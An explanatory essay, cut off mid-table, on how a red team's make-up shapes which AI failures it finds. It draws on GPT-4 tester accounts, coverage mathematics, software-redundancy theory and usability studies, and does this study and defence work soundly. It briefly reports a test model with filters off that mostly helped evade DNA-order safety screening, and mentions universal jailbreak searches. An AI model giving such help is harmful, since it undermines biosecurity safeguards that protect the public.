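# How the make-up of a red team shapes which AI risks are found

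## What AI red teams do and who has been on them

A red team is a group of people, or sometimes AI systems, that tries to make an AI model fail so that its developer learns of the failures before anyone else encounters them. A failure is any model behaviour that the tester, the developer or the people affected have reason to consider harmful or unsafe, such as giving an attacker usable help, repeating a demeaning stereotype or inventing a medical fact. Most of the work is conversation, in which a tester writes or speaks to the model, reads the reply, tries another approach and records what went wrong. The developer then retrains the model, adds a filter or decides to leave the problem unfixed.

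*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red team" to the US military of the 1960s, which used a red team to model Soviet behaviour and a blue team to represent the United States. In computer security, red-teaming means thinking through a system as an adversary would. A 2023 US presidential executive order on AI mentions red-teaming eight times and defines it as a structured effort to find flaws in a system. Feffer and colleagues object that this definition leaves practical questions open, including who besides the developers should take part.

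### The people who tested GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack its GPT-4 model in August 2022, about seven months before release, and more than fifty took part. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the document on risks and safety tests that accompanied the model, says the company approached researchers and industry professionals in thirteen fields, including fairness, alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. Because it chose people for prior research or experience in those areas, OpenAI wrote, the group had "a bias towards groups with specific educational and professional backgrounds", such as higher education or time in industry. Members also typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought its choices had probably affected how testers interpreted risks and how they probed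 the model's politics and values, and that its sourcing probably favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". It did not measure these effects.

For the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers. They were academics, teachers, lawyers, risk analysts and security researchers, largely from the US and Europe. Each had spent 10 to 40 hours testing the model, and most were paid about $100 an hour. With fifty testers, that comes to between 500 and 2,000 hours in total.

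These testers' findings often depended on their backgrounds. Roya Pakzad, a technology and human rights researcher, tested the model in English and Farsi and found that it made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, got such prejudiced replies about particular groups that he said the model seemed at one point "like a white person talking to me". Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering, got the model to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. After connecting the model to outside sources, he also got it to find a place to make the compound.

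Interviews like these are weak evidence. They cannot show whether a tester without Farsi, using translation software, would have reported the same thing as Pakzad, or how many others on the team ran into what Gollo saw. Murgia also reports that testers who shared a background in national security disagreed about how safe the model was. Another tester, Maarten Sap, an expert on toxic language who describes himself as queer, tried hard to get the model to talk him into conversion therapy, but it kept pushing back. His background shaped what he tested for, and the model's resistance is a useful finding that a list of failures would leave out.

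### Six stages, and where composition enters

A red team's composition is who is on it, described by credentials, discipline, country, language, demographic group and skill. Members' backgrounds can shape the result at every stage of an exercise. There are roughly six stages: choosing the scope, recruiting, elicitation, recognition, combining the reports, and the developer's decision.

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that OpenAI's internal staff generally make the first decisions about which areas to test, since they have seen the early evaluation results and know what the model is likely to be good at. Ideally they attach a hypothesis to each area: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Outside testers can then refine or extend the list. The backgrounds of internal staff therefore shape the testing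 before those of the external team do. For GPT-4, OpenAI chose areas partly from risks that people had already observed in AI systems and partly from uses that were attracting more customer interest. A harm that no earlier tester had reported, in a use that few customers had asked about, was much less likely to be included.

Companies then recruit to fit the scope. Ahmad and colleagues say that the ideal mix of professional background, education, gender, age, location and language may vary with the model. OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, whereas for the image generator DALL-E 3 it focused more on misleading pictures and bias in how the images represent people. This approach is sensible but somewhat circular. A company that has listed pathogens as a risk will look for biologists, but it has little reason to look for Swahili speakers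 unless it already suspects problems in Swahili.

Elicitation means getting the model to produce a failure. It may require an expert's question, local slang or persistence, and it also depends on the tester's tools. Testers who can write scripts can use direct programming access to automate their attempts, while testing in the ordinary consumer app is closer to how people will use the model. Subject experts are not always skilled at working with a model. OpenAI found that its domain experts struggled to get anything interesting out of the base version of GPT-4, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and it left that version out of the analysis.

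Recognizing that an output is a failure is a separate ability from getting the model to produce it. Someone who reads no Farsi can get a model to invent an event in Farsi and never know it. A layperson cannot tell whether a chemical procedure would work, and OpenAI gave this reason for hiring experts, saying that some high-risk areas "require expertise to evaluate". The same person may not have both abilities. A skilled attacker may get past every refusal but miss an insult that the person it targets would notice at once, while that person may have no idea how to get past the refusals.

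Ahmad and colleagues have testers file the exchange itself, a category, a risk level (such as low, medium or high) and notes on how they chose the level. Staff then combine the reports and turn some of the material into automated tests. Two testers may rate the same output differently because they picture different victims. Staff may also see a problem that only one tester found as an outlier, even when she was the only one on the team equipped to find it.

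Finally, the developer decides whether the model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to release with it, and what the next round of safety training should address, according to *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In a recent case, specialists' findings led OpenAI to change a model before release. SecureBio, an organisation of biosecurity specialists, received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered preliminary findings four days later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a test version with its outer biological filters switched off refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the safety screening of DNA orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused all such requests. OpenAI supplied an updated version that also refused them all, and released the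 model on November 17.

The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the gap was in one layer of protection. It would have mattered if somebody got around the filters or if OpenAI had lifted them for a trusted customer. It is still a good example of how a tester's discipline shapes what they find, because a tester would look for this gap only if they knew that companies screen DNA orders and how a person might try to get past the screening.

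### Specialists, crowds and language models

Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises they could find public reports on: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its Gopher model, two by Anthropic, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They found three kinds of team, which worked under different conditions.

| Team | Who is on it | Time and access | What it tends to leave out |
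|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen specialists | Experts in fields such as security, health care or law, from inside and outside the company | Open-ended work; sometimes a version without safety guardrails | Risks outside the priorities of academics and AI firms |
| Crowds | Workers from online platforms, or people attending an event | A time limit per person or per task; access only through a programming interface | Risks that take long or complex attacks |
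| Language models | Models that developers prompt or train to attack a model | Limits set by computing power and number of prompts; usually full access to the model's parameters | Failures that the automatic grader has not learned to detect |

Crowdworkers miss some risks because of their incentives as much as their knowledge. In Anthropic's 2022 study with crowdworkers, some people with limited time kept returning to one risk area because it was easy to get harmful replies there. When language models do the red teaming, human make-up still has an indirect effect, because a classifier trained on examples that people collected earlier usually decides whether a reply counts as offensive. Feffer and colleagues point out that such datasets cover only certain types of offence.

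The comparison cannot separate the effect of who the testers were from the effects of how much time and access they had, because these changed together. The experts, for example, also had more time. The sample is also small, with six cases found by searching for reports and news stories, and companies choose what to make public. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases. They usually disclosed what they had paid crowds but not what they had paid experts.

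Crowdsourced and automated red teaming are now done on a much larger scale than in that comparison. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws its attacks from 19 public competitions and, by the company's count, 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, released in 2026. Universal jailbreaks are attacks that get past a model's safeguards on almost any request.

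### What developers disclose about their testers

In 2024 OpenAI assembled a much broader team for GPT-4o, a model that handles speech as well as text. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the team had more than 100 external testers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. They reported expertise in 26 fields, twice as many as OpenAI had listed for GPT-4. The new fields included anthropology, child safety and linguistics. Testing ran in four phases from early March to late June, with 10 people in the first, 30 in the second and 65 in each of the last two. A version of the card from October 2024 lists the testers by name.

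The GPT-4o red team drew on more countries than GPT-4's, but these totals don't show how well each country or language was represented. A hundred people from 29 countries could mean three or four from each, or seventy from one country and a single person from most of the others. A tester who speaks another language may also have done all the testing in English. The models differed too, and much of the GPT-4o work concerned risks that only speech introduces, such as the rare cases in which the model began to imitate the user's voice. Comparing the two teams' findings therefore can't isolate the effect of recruiting from more countries.

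In OpenAI's documents of 2026, organisations are more prominent than individuals. The GPT-5.6 card's passage on safeguard testing mentions "expert humans and external testers". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in models. In November, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) grouped OpenAI's capability assessments under biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, three areas that require rare technical credentials. OpenAI still includes individual experts, listing probing by subject-matter experts as one of its three forms of outside testing, alongside independent evaluations and reviews of its methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), an outside assessment of AI companies,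 also describes testers by institution, sorting what companies disclose by testing organisation and kind of access.

The institution that evaluators come from gives some information about the make-up of their team, and critics have begun to use it that way. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names three evaluators: METR, a nonprofit whose team now has access much like an employee's; SecureBio; and the consultancy Accenture. The company asks evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in it, and to have expertise in assessing the most advanced models. Few people outside a small professional world have that expertise. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looked at the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, and found the same names recurring on their boards and elsewhere. He argues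 that, with a few exceptions, the groups belong to an ecosystem that grew on money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports similar attacks on some evaluators. The criticism is mostly about conflicts of interest. The same overlap could also produce a shared blind spot, a failure that every member of a team is unlikely to find. However, a common funder is weak evidence of a blind spot, and neither author points to a failure that these groups missed.

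Evaluators also work on the companies' terms. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes access to unreleased models as voluntary, and one interviewee attributed the short testing windows and limited access to the need to stay on good terms with companies. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters investigation, according to which Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators may publish because they are concerned about trade secrets. Outsiders may now have less information about who tested for which risks, and what they found, than the GPT-4 system card gave readers in 2023.

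### The argument that recruitment biases discovery

OpenAI's admission about GPT-4 implies an argument with three premises:

1. Testers differ in which failures they find.
2. The differences follow traits that recruiters select on, such as credentials, discipline, country and language.
3. Nothing else before release catches what the team misses.

If all three hold, recruitment biases which risks a developer discovers in time to do something about them.

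Different testers seem bound to find different problems, but they could still find the same serious ones. If a model's serious failures are so easy to produce that any fifty competent people would find them, it hardly matters which fifty the developer hires.

The link between what testers find and the traits recruiters select for is easier to doubt. Testers' findings might differ because of persistence, skill at phrasing prompts or early luck, none of which appears on a CV. In that case, replacing ten American testers with ten Kenyans would change the list of failures only as much as replacing them with ten other Americans would. The split among GPT-4's national security testers hints at this kind of variation within a field. Pakzad's results in Farsi point the other way, since testers who cannot read a language are very unlikely to recognise failures in it.

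Other checks can catch risks that a red team misses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed test sets, monitoring during training and during use inside the company, simulated deployment, and adversarial audits. Automated searches for jailbreaks are a further check. But these checks arguably tend to miss the same things as the team, because some tests are based on what the team found. OpenAI built several of its GPT-4o evaluations from red teamers' reports, and Ahmad and colleagues present this as a regular use of red-team results. OpenAI also lists its fixed test sets under "known risks". A failure that no tester reported is therefore less likely to have its own test.

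Monitoring real conversations partly avoids this problem, because users create situations that no tester thought of. But a person or an automated system must still recognise the failures in the logs, and before release the only users are the company's own staff and its testers. Heather Frase, who tested GPT-4 for its ability to aid crimes, told Murgia that systems behave differently once people use them for real purposes. She called for a public ledger of incidents, though a ledger can record a failure only after it has reached the people it can hurt.

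## How overlap between testers limits what a team finds

A new member improves a red team only by finding failures that the rest of the team would miss. Two teams of equal size and equal average skill can therefore find very different shares of a model's failures. A short formula describes this effect precisely and shows when a company should hire a weaker tester over a stronger one.

Suppose that a model has a fixed list of failures. Failure $j$ has a weight $w_j$ for its importance, and the weights add up to 1. Tester $i$ has a probability $p_{ij}$ of finding failure $j$ in the time available, where finding it means both getting the model to produce it and recognising it. Coverage is the weighted share of these failures that at least one member of the team finds. If the testers work independently, the chance that all of them miss failure $j$ is the product of their individual chances of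 missing it, so expected coverage is

$$\sum_j w_j \Big[ 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_{ij}) \Big]$$

Each failure a red team finds counts once, however many testers find it. A developer can act on a single transcript in which the model gives dangerous help, even if 49 other testers saw nothing wrong. Averaging the testers' results would be a mistake. When people estimate a number, high and low guesses can offset each other, so the average can beat most of the guesses (the next section covers the diversity prediction theorem, which gives the size of this gain). In a search there are no opposite errors to cancel, and testers who find nothing would lower the average even though they don't make a colleague's find any less useful.

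Voting can also discard a problem that only one tester found. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 AI models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority answer was right only 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong tended to pick the same wrong option. When only a few models were right, nobody could have known which to believe without an answer key. Red teamers have an advantage because they hand in a transcript that someone else can check, but one find is enough only if the staff who read the reports can tell that it is real.

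### Two failures and three testers

Suppose a model has two failures that count equally. Specialist A has a 0.8 probability of finding the first and a 0.1 probability of finding the second. For specialist B, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.6. On average A finds 45% of the failures and B finds 35%, so a company that ranked applicants by individual score would look for a second person like A. A third applicant, C, differs from A but is unskilled, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15.

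| Team | Finds failure 1 | Finds failure 2 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two testers like A | 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% | 57.5% |
| A and B | 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 82% | 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 64% | 73% |
| A and C | 1 − 0.2 × 0.95 = 81% | 1 − 0.9 × 0.85 = 23.5% | about 52% |

The second A mostly finds what the first A has already found, and adds 12.5 points. B adds 28 points despite scoring lower alone. (Averaging A's and B's scores would give 40%, which would wrongly suggest that adding B made the team worse than A alone.) C adds only about 7 points, despite being slightly better than A at finding the second failure. A newcomer who never found the first failure would need about a 28% chance of finding the second to add as much as another A. A newcomer therefore has to be reasonably good at something the rest of the team is bad at, not just different from them.

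The best pair of testers also depends on how much weight each failure is given. If the first failure has more than about 76% of the total weight, two testers like A do better than A with B. People who disagree about who should be on a red team may therefore be disagreeing about which harms matter most.

The formula describes testers who work alone and pool their lists at the end. Real teams may do worse if members copy each other's ideas and concentrate on one area, or better if they read each other's transcripts. For example, one tester might have a 90% chance of getting a model to produce a certain insult but only a 10% chance of recognising it as one, while a colleague has a 10% chance of producing it and a 90% chance of recognising it. Working alone, each has a 9% chance of finding the failure, and their pooled lists will include it about 17% of the time. If the colleague reads the first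 tester's transcripts, the chance that the pair finds it rises to at least 81%.

### Why more testers from one pool find less and less

Companies often hire testers similar to the ones they already have. Suppose that each such tester has a 50% chance of finding any given easy failure and a 1% chance of finding any given hard one, and that half of a model's failures are easy and half are hard. Ten testers will find nearly all the easy failures and just under 10% of the hard ones, or about 55% of all failures. Someone who knew only that the average tester finds 25.5% of the failures would expect ten testers to find about 95% (1 − 0.745¹⁰). Hiring another ten similar testers adds about four percentage points. The team would need 69 such testers in total to have an even chance of finding any particular hard failure.

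A blind spot that all the testers share is the hard part of the overlap problem. It can arise even when no one copies anyone else, so telling the testers to work separately does not remove it.

Software engineers worked out the theory of this in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program. A computer would run all the versions and take the majority answer. Engineers already did something similar with hardware, where spare parts tend to wear out independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs are different. They defined a function $\theta(x)$, the share of a population of programmers whose versions would fail on input $x$. If two versions come from programmers chosen at random, the probability that both fail on a random input is

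$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is what the result would be if the programs failed independently. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally hard. So even programmers who have never met will write programs that fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If one program has failed on an input, that input is probably difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too.

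To apply this to a red team, let $\theta$ be the share of possible testers who would miss a given failure. In the example with easy and hard failures, the miss rates are 0.5 and 0.99, which average 0.745. If testers missed failures independently, two testers would both miss 55.5% of the failures, and the variance in miss rates adds another 6 points. Eckhardt and Lee worried that in voting programs a majority of faulty versions could outvote a correct minority. Red teams avoid this problem because, in the coverage formula, an extra tester can never make coverage worse.

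Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the probability that both versions fail becomes

$$E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The pair then finds more than it would if the two methods were independent. Suppose a company replaces one of the ten testers above with someone from a second pool, for whom the easy and hard halves are reversed. Coverage rises from 55% to 77%. With five testers from each pool it reaches 97%, slightly above the 95% that looked too optimistic before. A real second pool is unlikely to reverse the first so exactly, so these figures are the most a company could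 hope for.

### An experiment with planted faults

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the same mathematics to people looking for faults in a single program, which is much closer to red teaming. It used data from an experiment in which psychologists had trained computer science students to find faults in two simulated railway signalling programs. Half the students learned to check the code and half to test how the program behaved. The experimenters knew what there was to find because they had planted eight faults in each program, based on ones they had seen at signalling contractors. The analysis covers 27 checkers and 36 testers.

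In the second program, the average checker missed 44% of the faults and the average tester missed 49%. From the miss rates for each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two checkers would together miss 25.3%, two testers 32.9%, and one of each 17.9%. The mixed pair would have missed 21.7% if the checker's and tester's misses were independent, but it did better because the two groups tended to miss different faults. One fault was missed by 94% of testers and 15% of checkers, while another was missed by 81% of checkers and 28% of testers.

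The result was weaker for the first program, where the covariance was slightly positive and the mixed pair would miss 19.9%, compared with 23.5% for two checkers. The mixed pair was still the best choice, but how much it helped depended on which faults the program contained.

The participants were all computer science students who differed mainly in the training and method the experimenters gave them. A company might therefore get some of the benefit of a varied team by giving similar people different tools and tasks. The experiment did not test whether people from different countries or professions would differ as much. It was also small, with eight faults per program, and the results for pairs were calculated without having participants work together.

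Littlewood and colleagues also proved a more general result. If using method A twice would work as well as using method B twice, then using each once works better than either. With several such methods, it is best to spread effort across them as evenly as possible. When this condition isn't met, mixing methods can do worse. In the earlier example, C's weak spots differ somewhat from A's, and the covariance of their miss rates is negative, but C finds so little that A is better paired with a second A. In practice, recruiters will rarely know whether two kinds of tester meet the condition.

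### What usability testers find

Since around 1990, usability researchers have been measuring the overlap between evaluators who look for product features that will confuse users or slow them down. Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, ran four experiments in which individuals found only between 20% and 51% of the problems in an interface. Combining several people's lists gave much better results.

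Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, compared novices, specialists and double specialists. They all read the same short printed dialogue between a customer and a telephone banking system, which contained 16 known problems. The novices were computer science students with no usability training. The specialists had worked or taken graduate degrees in usability, and the double specialists also had experience with telephone systems. Nielsen drew many random groups from each category and counted a problem as found if at least one member had found it. The last column below shows what a group would find if every problem were equally easy to spot.

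| Evaluators | Average for one person | Group size | Found by the group | Expected if all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 novices | 22% | 5 | 51% | 71% |
| 19 specialists | 41% | 5 | 87% | 93% |
| 14 double specialists | 60% | 3 | 90% | 94% |

The novices fell furthest short because some problems were much easier for them to notice than others. More than half of them noticed each of the three worst problems, such as an error message that appeared only after the customer had entered all the details of a transfer. But only 3% objected that the system made customers press the # key when it didn't need to, and none noticed that it used "press" and "enter" for the same action. With Nielsen's rates for each problem, the coverage formula gives 49% for five novices, close to the 51% he found. This confirms that uneven difficulty explains the shortfall, but it doesn't test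 how real teams work, because Nielsen combined the lists of people who had worked alone.

Specialist knowledge removed only some blind spots. The double specialists were at least 30 percentage points ahead of the ordinary specialists on five problems, all of which involved using a telephone or hearing a menu instead of seeing it. On several others the two groups did about equally well. Only 21% of the double specialists reported that the error message gave the customer no idea how to fix the error, although Nielsen classed this as a major fault. Nielsen's own original list lacked six of the 16 problems, which he added after reading what others had found.

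This is fairly good evidence that people with the right background find particular problems that others miss. The closest red-team equivalent might be a chemist who is also skilled at getting models to misbehave. Even novices in Nielsen's study usually caught the three worst problems, which supports the sceptical view that any competent team will find the most serious failures. I would be more cautious about this for AI, because Nielsen's evaluators had the problems in front of them on paper and only needed to recognise them. A red teamer first has to find a conversation that produces the failure, among an enormous number of possible ones, and the worst failures may be among the hardest to produce.

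Nielsen's percentages also leave out any problem that all 64 evaluators missed, so they overstate the share of problems each group found. Red teams have the same difficulty on a larger scale, and a later section covers ways to estimate how many failures nobody has found.

### The evaluator effect

Evaluators with similar training also find different problems. *The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed eleven studies in which several people had evaluated the same system by the same method. Of the problems that at least one of two evaluators found, both found between 5% and 65% on average, depending on the study. Both novices and experienced evaluators disagreed, about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute the disagreement to vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. Vague criteria probably affect red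 teams more, since "harmful" is at least as vague as "hard to use".

Some of the disagreement comes from evaluators choosing different tasks and watching different users. In *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, Sauro collected 33 results and found a median agreement of 27%. In the nine where evaluators had watched exactly the same users, the median was 59%. Those evaluators could differ only in what they noticed and reported, so the comparison roughly separates elicitation from recognition and suggests that both matter. But the nine results came from different products and researchers, so the gap between 27% and 59% doesn't precisely measure the effect of either.

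Evaluators who watch the same recordings often find different problems. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, gave four evaluators the same four videotaped sessions. Together they found 93 problems. Only 20% were found by all four evaluators, and 46% were each found by just one. Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, repeated the exercise with 19 experienced professionals in two groups. The average person reported about a third of the problems that their group found, and 40% to 50% of those that at least one member considered serious. They also disagreed about severity. Of the problems that several people reported, 24% to 30% were rated critical by one person and minor by another.

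Chance alone can produce agreement this low, even if evaluators don't have different blind spots. If two people each independently have a probability $p$ of noticing any given problem, their expected agreement is roughly $p/(2-p)$. With $p$ at 43%, that comes to 27%, the same as Sauro's median. To show that recruitment matters, a study needs to find that people from different groups overlap less than people from the same group, or that the groups find particular failures at different rates. Nielsen's study does the second. Most of the evidence on the evaluator effect does neither, so it supports having more evaluators but gives little guidance on where to recruit them.

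Someone also has to decide when two reports describe the same problem, and a strict judge will find much less overlap than a lenient one. Sauro found only one study that explained how this was decided. A red team faces the same choice whenever two testers get similar bad advice from a model in different ways.

### Two hospital teams and the doses nobody gave

Hospitals sometimes use failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists everything that could go wrong in a procedure before it does. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked the work of two such teams against records of real incidents. The teams came from two teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust, and each included several professions. Both analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible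 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, so the teams identified 83 different failures in total.

Those 83 still left out the most common one, omitted doses, where a patient did not get the drug. Shebl and colleagues found 22 relevant incidents in three years of the trust's reports, and nine were of kinds that neither team had listed. Seven of the nine were omitted doses, and the other two involved giving the drug by the wrong route. The teams' lists differed a great deal, yet both missed an important problem, so low overlap between two teams does not mean that they have covered everything between them.

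It is unclear why both teams missed omitted doses, but Nielsen's study offers one possible explanation. His evaluators found it harder to notice that something was missing when they read a design on paper than when they used a working system, perhaps because people using a system get stuck when they reach the missing part. The hospital teams were also working from a description of the process. If that is why they missed the omitted doses, adding another profession to the team might have helped less than watching nurses on the ward or reading the incident reports first. Red teamers could similarly overlook a warning that a model should have given, because the transcript contains no offensive sentence for them to notice.

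The evidence is limited because it covers only twenty-two incidents, and staff do not report everything that goes wrong. The teams also imagined failures instead of trying to cause them, which is closer to deciding what a red team should test than to testing itself. The findings are still a useful warning about that first stage.

Another hospital study, in Sri Lanka, found more overlap, and its teams were more alike. Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, divided 13 pharmacists from one hospital into two teams with the same facilitator. The teams listed 48 and 42 failures in how the pharmacy dispensed drugs. The paper reports 69 of these 90 entries as common to both teams, but its table lists only 24 shared failures, so the exact overlap depends on how one counts. The result fits the idea that similar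 people think of similar failures, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. High agreement also doesn't show that the pharmacists found most of what could go wrong, because both teams may have missed the same failures.

### Repeating one AI model or mixing several

AI models that search software for security flaws allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can run the same model repeatedly. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten small models could find 95 publicly recorded flaws in real programs. The best model found 65 of them in four passes. One pass each by the best model and the next three found 68 on average. This is the same pattern as with A and B, but the gain is only three flaws, and the researchers chose the four models after seeing how well each had done.

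Mixing models helped more with cost. Twelve passes split between three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for about half the price of the best model's four passes. More searching also produced more reports to review, many of which matched none of the 95 flaws.

Even with a briefing on the code, all ten models missed the same 11 flaws, nine of which were in C programs. Ten different models could therefore share a blind spot. But the median model also did worst on C, so the missed flaws may just be very hard for any searcher to find.

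*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) found similar variety on a larger set. A scanner run twice with each of 24 configurations of AI models found 265 confirmed security flaws in total. The best configuration found 160 of these (60.4%), and 38 were found with only one model. But two runs of the same model also differed, with agreement between 35% and 83%. Some of the apparent variety between models is therefore due to chance, and a second run of the same model would have found some of the flaws that a different model added.

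In these studies, as in red teaming, one find is enough and some flaws are much harder to find than others. But a security flaw has a definite location and cause, whereas two sensible people may disagree about whether a model's reply is demeaning. All 95 flaws in *HoF-Bench* also came from an AI scanner made by AISLE, the company that ran the study, so the test cannot include a flaw that only a human would notice. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes a related objection to contests between human and automated red teams. Automated attackers find more failures on fixed benchmarks, faster and more cheaply, but this cannot show whether the benchmark matches the harms that a model causes in use. The coverage formula likewise gives no weight to a harm that is missing from its list.

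A company also cannot assume that testers with different labels will find different things. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that "vendor labels are weak evidence of independence" for AI models, because vendors train on overlapping public data, build on common base models and use the same tests. It recommends measuring how often models fail together, and measuring again after every update. The same caution seems right for people who work for different employers but learned the subject in the same way. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) interviewed 22 people who red team language models, and none reported doing this work with experts from outside computer science. The interviews did not measure overlap in what these people find, but if they share a blind spot, hiring more computer scientists from other companies would do little to reveal it.

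## What the theorems on diverse groups prove

The coverage formula shows why testers who find different things make a better team, but a recruiter usually has to choose people before knowing what any of them will find. Advocates of varied teams often appeal to two theorems that the social scientist Scott Page popularized in his 2007 book *The Difference*. The diversity prediction theorem, which Page sums up as "collective ability equals individual ability plus diversity", is about averaging people's estimates. The Hong-Page theorem, which he sums up as "diversity trumps ability", is about people searching for a solution together. These are separate results, though the slogans sound like two versions of one claim. Only the Hong-Page theorem deals with searching, which is most of what a red team does.

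### Averaging estimates

Suppose a company asks three testers how many out of 100 attempts by a novice would get past one of its model's safeguards. The true number is 10, and the testers guess 6, 14 and 13. Their average is 11, which is closer than any single guess.

The diversity prediction theorem explains how this happens. Write $T$ for the true value, $s_i$ for the guess of tester $i$ and $\bar{s}$ for the average of the $n$ guesses. Then

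$$(\bar{s} - T)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - T)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2$$

The squared error of the average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus the variance of the guesses, which measures how widely they spread around their average. In the example, the squared errors are 16, 16 and 9, with an average of 13.67. The squared distances from the average guess, 11, are 25, 9 and 4, with an average of 12.67. The difference is 1, which is the squared error of the average guess.

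The proof starts by splitting each tester's error into two parts, $s_i - T = (s_i - \bar{s}) + (\bar{s} - T)$. Squaring this and averaging over the testers gives the variance, plus the squared error of the average, plus a cross term that is a multiple of the average of $s_i - \bar{s}$. The cross term is zero because differences above and below a mean cancel out. Subtracting the variance from both sides gives the theorem. Krogh and Vedelsby published the same identity in 1995 for groups of neural networks.

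Because the theorem is an identity, it holds for any list of numbers, including random ones, so it can't be evidence that diverse groups estimate well. More diversity helps only if the variance rises by more than the average squared error does. If the company replaces the tester who guessed 13 with one who guesses 22, the variance rises from 12.67 to 42.67, but the average squared error rises by more, from 13.67 to 58.67. The team's estimate is now 14, and its squared error is 16 instead of 1.

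Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, describes the roles of ability and diversity in this theorem as asymmetric. Accurate individuals guarantee an accurate average, but widely spread guesses don't. Since the squared error of the average can't be negative, the variance can never be larger than the average squared error, so a wide spread guarantees only that some of the individuals are far off.

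The theorem applies only when everyone is already estimating the same quantity, so it doesn't apply directly to finding unknown failures. Suppose that ten testers estimate the probability that a model can reveal a certain dangerous procedure. Nine say 0, and the tenth says 1 because she has a transcript in which it did. The average is 0.1. The theorem holds, since the squared error of the average (0.81) equals the average squared error of the testers (0.9) minus the variance of their estimates (0.09), but the company would do better to read the transcript than to use the average. If nobody had thought of the procedure, there would be no estimates to average. The theorem is useful mainly for numbers that testers attach to failures they already know about, such as ratings of severity.

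### The Hong-Page simulation

In *Making the Difference*, Page treats prediction and problem solving as separate cases and attributes the benefits of diversity in problem solving to combinations of tools. The main result comes from an earlier paper, Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants, all of them capable, with scores from 60% to 90%. They argue that under some conditions a group of 20 applicants chosen at random does better than a group of 20 of the top scorers.

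They first showed this with a computer simulation in which problem solvers look for a high value among 2,000 points in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver has three different step lengths between 1 and 12, which it uses in a fixed order. A solver with steps 1, 4 and 11 first looks one point ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then looks four points ahead of wherever it is, then eleven, then one again, and stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value.

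There are 1,320 such solvers. Hong and Page scored each one by the value at which it stopped, averaged over all 2,000 starting points. They then compared a team of the highest scorers with a team of solvers picked at random. Each member started where the previous one had stopped, and the team finished when no member could improve on the current point. The table gives averages over 50 trials.

| Longest step allowed | Team size | Team of the best | Random team |
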